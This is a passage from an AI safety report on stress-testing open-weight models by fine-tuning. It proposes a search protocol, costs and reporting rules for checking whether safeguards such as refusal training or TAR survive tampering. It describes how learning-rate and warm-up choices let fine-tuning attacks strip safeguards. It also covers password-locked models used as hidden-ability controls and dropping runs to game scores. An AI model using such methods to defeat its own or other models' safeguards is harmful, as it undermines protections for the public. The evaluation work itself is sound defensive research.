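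These rules work better together. The assessor runs the same minimum number of trials on every model and reports the best score at that point, so that readers can compare models. If the score is still rising, the assessor keeps searching until it levels off or the search has gone well beyond what the likely attackers could do.

### How wide the search should be

There is a good case for a modest search. On ordinary models, many settings give nearly the same result, and O'Neill and colleagues found that a single well-chosen LoRA learning rate did almost as well as tuning each case. In their LoRA runs, dataset explained 56% to 87% of the variation in final loss, while learning rate and batch size each explained 7% or less. These figures somewhat overstate how much more the dataset matters, because some datasets are harder to predict and the analysis left out the runs that failed completely.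 Still, an assessor with a month could easily gain more from improving the training data than from trying a hundredth learning rate.

Excessive caution also has drawbacks. UK AISI's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* credits open-weight systems with increasing transparency, allowing more people to test for weaknesses and reducing market concentration. A developer who withholds a model because of an attack that nobody would realistically carry out gives up those benefits for little gain in safety.

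A wide search matters most when the model has a safeguard. TAR looked robust under one schedule and failed under another, so evidence from ordinary models doesn't reliably apply to models with safeguards. Casper and colleagues note that developers often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of harmful examples, yet in tests by other teams even the best safeguards added after pretraining have lasted only several hundred steps. Filtering the pretraining data may not be enough either. In October 2026, UK AISI reported that it worked well in open-weight protein models but that its effects did not necessarily survive fine-tuning.

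Attackers can also share their successes. Once somebody uploads a working version, nobody else has to tune anything. Casper and colleagues report that people have already fine-tuned thousands of open-weight language models to disable safeguards. An assessor's search should therefore be compared with the combined searches of everyone who might publish a result. If 1% of configurations defeat a safeguard, an assessor who runs 40 random trials has a one-in-three chance of finding one. Five hundred hobbyists who run four random trials each will almost certainly find at least one between them.

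How much searching is reasonable therefore depends on what the developer wants to claim. A modest search is probably enough to show that training can remove an ordinary model's refusals, or that a model without special safeguards is far below a danger threshold. Showing that a safeguard will hold requires a much wider search. The Code similarly requires tests of safeguards to be broader and deeper the more the decision depends on them.

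A developer can also get help with the search before a release becomes irreversible. Casper and colleagues discuss releasing models in stages, for example by first letting outsiders fine-tune a model on the developer's own computers. If the outsiders find a setting the assessor missed, the developer can still withdraw the model.

### A minimum protocol

The protocol below is a starting point for a model that might be released with open weights. Most steps are there because leaving them out produced a misleading result in at least one experiment described earlier.

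| Step | Reason |
|---|---|
| Write down the search ranges, stopping rule and utility constraint before the first trial | The assessor can't then stop at a convenient score |
| Test the set-up on a password-locked model and on invented facts | A method that misses a known ability can't show that an unknown one is absent |
| Sweep the learning rate separately for each model and each training method | LoRA and full-weight training need different rates, and a safeguard can change the best one |
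| Try a short and a long warm-up | A longer warm-up made an unreliable attack on TAR work consistently |
| Put adapters on all layers, and tune at least one full-weight run | A small adapter may not have room for a new subject |
| Train for several different lengths | Some models need many passes over the data, while others get worse |
| Run the best configuration with at least five seeds | One run against a hardened model may fail by chance |
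| Discard models that have lost too much general ability | The highest score may otherwise come from a model nobody could use |
| Choose the winner on one set of questions and score it on another | The best of many noisy scores tends to be too high |

If the best learning rate is at the edge of the range, the assessor should extend the range and continue the sweep. Validation loss is good enough for choosing the learning rate, but the task score should determine how long to train. It also makes sense to report the best score under both a strict and a looser utility constraint.

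### What it would cost

Suppose an assessor wants to know how well a model with 7 billion weights could learn a harmless specialist subject, such as maritime law, from 18,000 documents averaging 1,000 tokens each. The Deep Ignorance attacks processed about 9 million tokens per GPU-hour on H200 processors, with a model of almost the same size. At that speed, one pass through the 18 million tokens would take about two GPU-hours.

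The estimate uses the same speed for LoRA and full-weight training because their steps take nearly the same time. O'Neill and colleagues found that batch size changed the time per epoch by only about 10%. Software startup and the final evaluation added about 30% to their training time, and the last line before the total accounts for this.

| Stage | Runs | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|
| Password-locked control: one run to lock the model, six short runs to unlock it | 7 | 5 |
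| Invented facts: three rates for each method, ten passes over a short text | 6 | 12 |
| LoRA sweep: six rates and two warm-ups, on a quarter of the data | 12 | 6 |
| Full-weight sweep: five rates and two warm-ups, on a quarter of the data | 10 | 5 |
| Each method's best rate and the rates on either side, on all the data | 6 | 12 |
| Each method for two, four and eight epochs | 6 | 56 |
| Four more seeds for each method's best configuration, assuming four epochs | 8 | 64 |
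| Start-up and evaluation | | 48 |
| Total | 55 | 208 |

At $4 per GPU-hour, the whole protocol costs a little over $800. A machine with eight GPUs could finish it in 26 hours, well within the Code's 20 business days. The four attacks on each Deep Ignorance model took about 136 GPU-hours, so the protocol uses about one and a half times as much GPU time.

The two learning-rate sweeps use only 11 of the 208 GPU-hours, although a bad learning rate can halve the score. Most of the money goes on long runs and repeated seeds, so an assessor who has to save money should cut those before the sweeps, unless early runs with the same settings give very different scores.

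This cost covers only training and a simple automated test. Expert graders, long agentic tasks and laboratory studies could easily cost more than all the training. If the assessor only wants to know whether fine-tuning can remove refusals, the cost is much lower, since a 40-trial TamperBench search takes about three GPU-hours. Comparing a defended model with an undefended one nearly doubles the cost, because each needs its own search.

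### Searching on a small model first

GPU time rises roughly in proportion to the number of weights. For a model with 70 billion weights, one pass through the same text would take about 20 GPU-hours and the full protocol about 2,080. The assessor can cut this by more than half by running the protocol on a 7-billion-weight model from the same family and then checking the main results on the large one.

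On the large model, the assessor tries each method's best learning rate and the rates on either side for one epoch (120 GPU-hours). The assessor then trains with the better method for four epochs and for eight epochs (240 GPU-hours), and repeats the four-epoch run with two more seeds (160 GPU-hours). Including the 160 GPU-hours spent on the small model, training takes 680 GPU-hours, and adding 30% for start-up and evaluation brings the total to about 880.

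The learning rate is the setting most likely to carry over from one model to another. O'Neill and colleagues used their single LoRA rate without further tuning on a model with 235 billion weights. On three of four datasets, this model reached a lower loss than their 80-billion-weight model, as its size would suggest. But in their sweeps, larger models became unstable first at very high rates, so the highest rate that is safe for a small model may be too high for a large one.

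Training length carries over less well from small models to large ones. In the same study, a model with 1.7 billion weights overfitted faster than the 8-billion-weight models did, so the plan above includes retesting two lengths on the large model.

Comparing the large model with the small one can also reveal poor tuning. *Model evals for dangerous capabilities* suggests evaluating smaller models to forecast how a larger one will perform. O'Neill and colleagues found that the best achievable loss fell with model size on every dataset. If the large model has a higher loss than its smaller relative after training on the same data, poor tuning is the most likely explanation. For mixture-of-experts models, the right size for this comparison is roughly the geometric mean of the total and active weights. A model with 30.5 billion weights, of which 3.3 billion are active for each token, is therefore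 comparable to a dense model with about 10 billion weights.

If a safeguard exists only on the large model, the assessor can't use a small model to find out whether the safeguard has moved the best learning rate or made the first training steps unstable. The assessor therefore has to repeat the full learning-rate and warm-up sweeps on the large model.

### What to report and what to withhold

Readers can't judge a low score without knowing how the assessor searched. The public account should include the range tested for each setting, whether the best values were at the edge of that range, and the number of trials and seeds. It should also give the total compute, the share of hidden ability recovered in the positive control, and the best configuration's score on both sets of questions. A plot of the expected best score against the number of trials would help readers see whether the search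 stopped too soon.

The assessor should also report failed trials. If a run crashes because of a software fault, the assessor can fix the fault and repeat the run, but a run that diverges, teaches the model nothing or breaks the utility constraint counts as a result. O'Neill and colleagues planned 1,008 runs on their dense models and reported that 38 never beat the untrained model. All 38 used LoRA at the highest learning rate, so readers can tell that the sweep included high enough learning rates. If most failures were spread across the range, readers would suspect a fault in the set-up.

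Leaving out runs can also manipulate the result. METR advises never excluding or repeating runs to lower the total score, and treats a significant drop after such changes as evidence of gaming.

The assessor should withhold the fine-tuned weights and any hazardous training data, test questions and model answers. Publishing search ranges and trial counts carries much less risk, because ordinary learning rates are already in the research literature and an attacker can find a good one for a few dollars.

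Deciding what to publish is harder when an unusual setting defeats a particular safeguard. If the model hasn't been released, the assessor can tell the developer, who can repair the safeguard or hold the model back. After release, nobody can repair the copies, so publishing the exact configuration would save attackers some work. Publishing nothing would be worse, since other developers might adopt the same safeguard without knowing that it fails. It seems best to publish the failure and the kind of setting responsible, such as the learning-rate schedule or the optimiser, and to give the exact values only to the developer and the regulator.

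The European Commission's Code already allows for this division. Signatories keep a detailed description of their evaluations for at least ten years after a model goes on the market and give it to the EU's AI Office on request. They also publish a summary, but may remove details that would weaken their safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information. Under a similar arrangement, OpenAI could have published the number of runs and seeds behind its gpt-oss result and shown the learning rates to a regulator in confidence.
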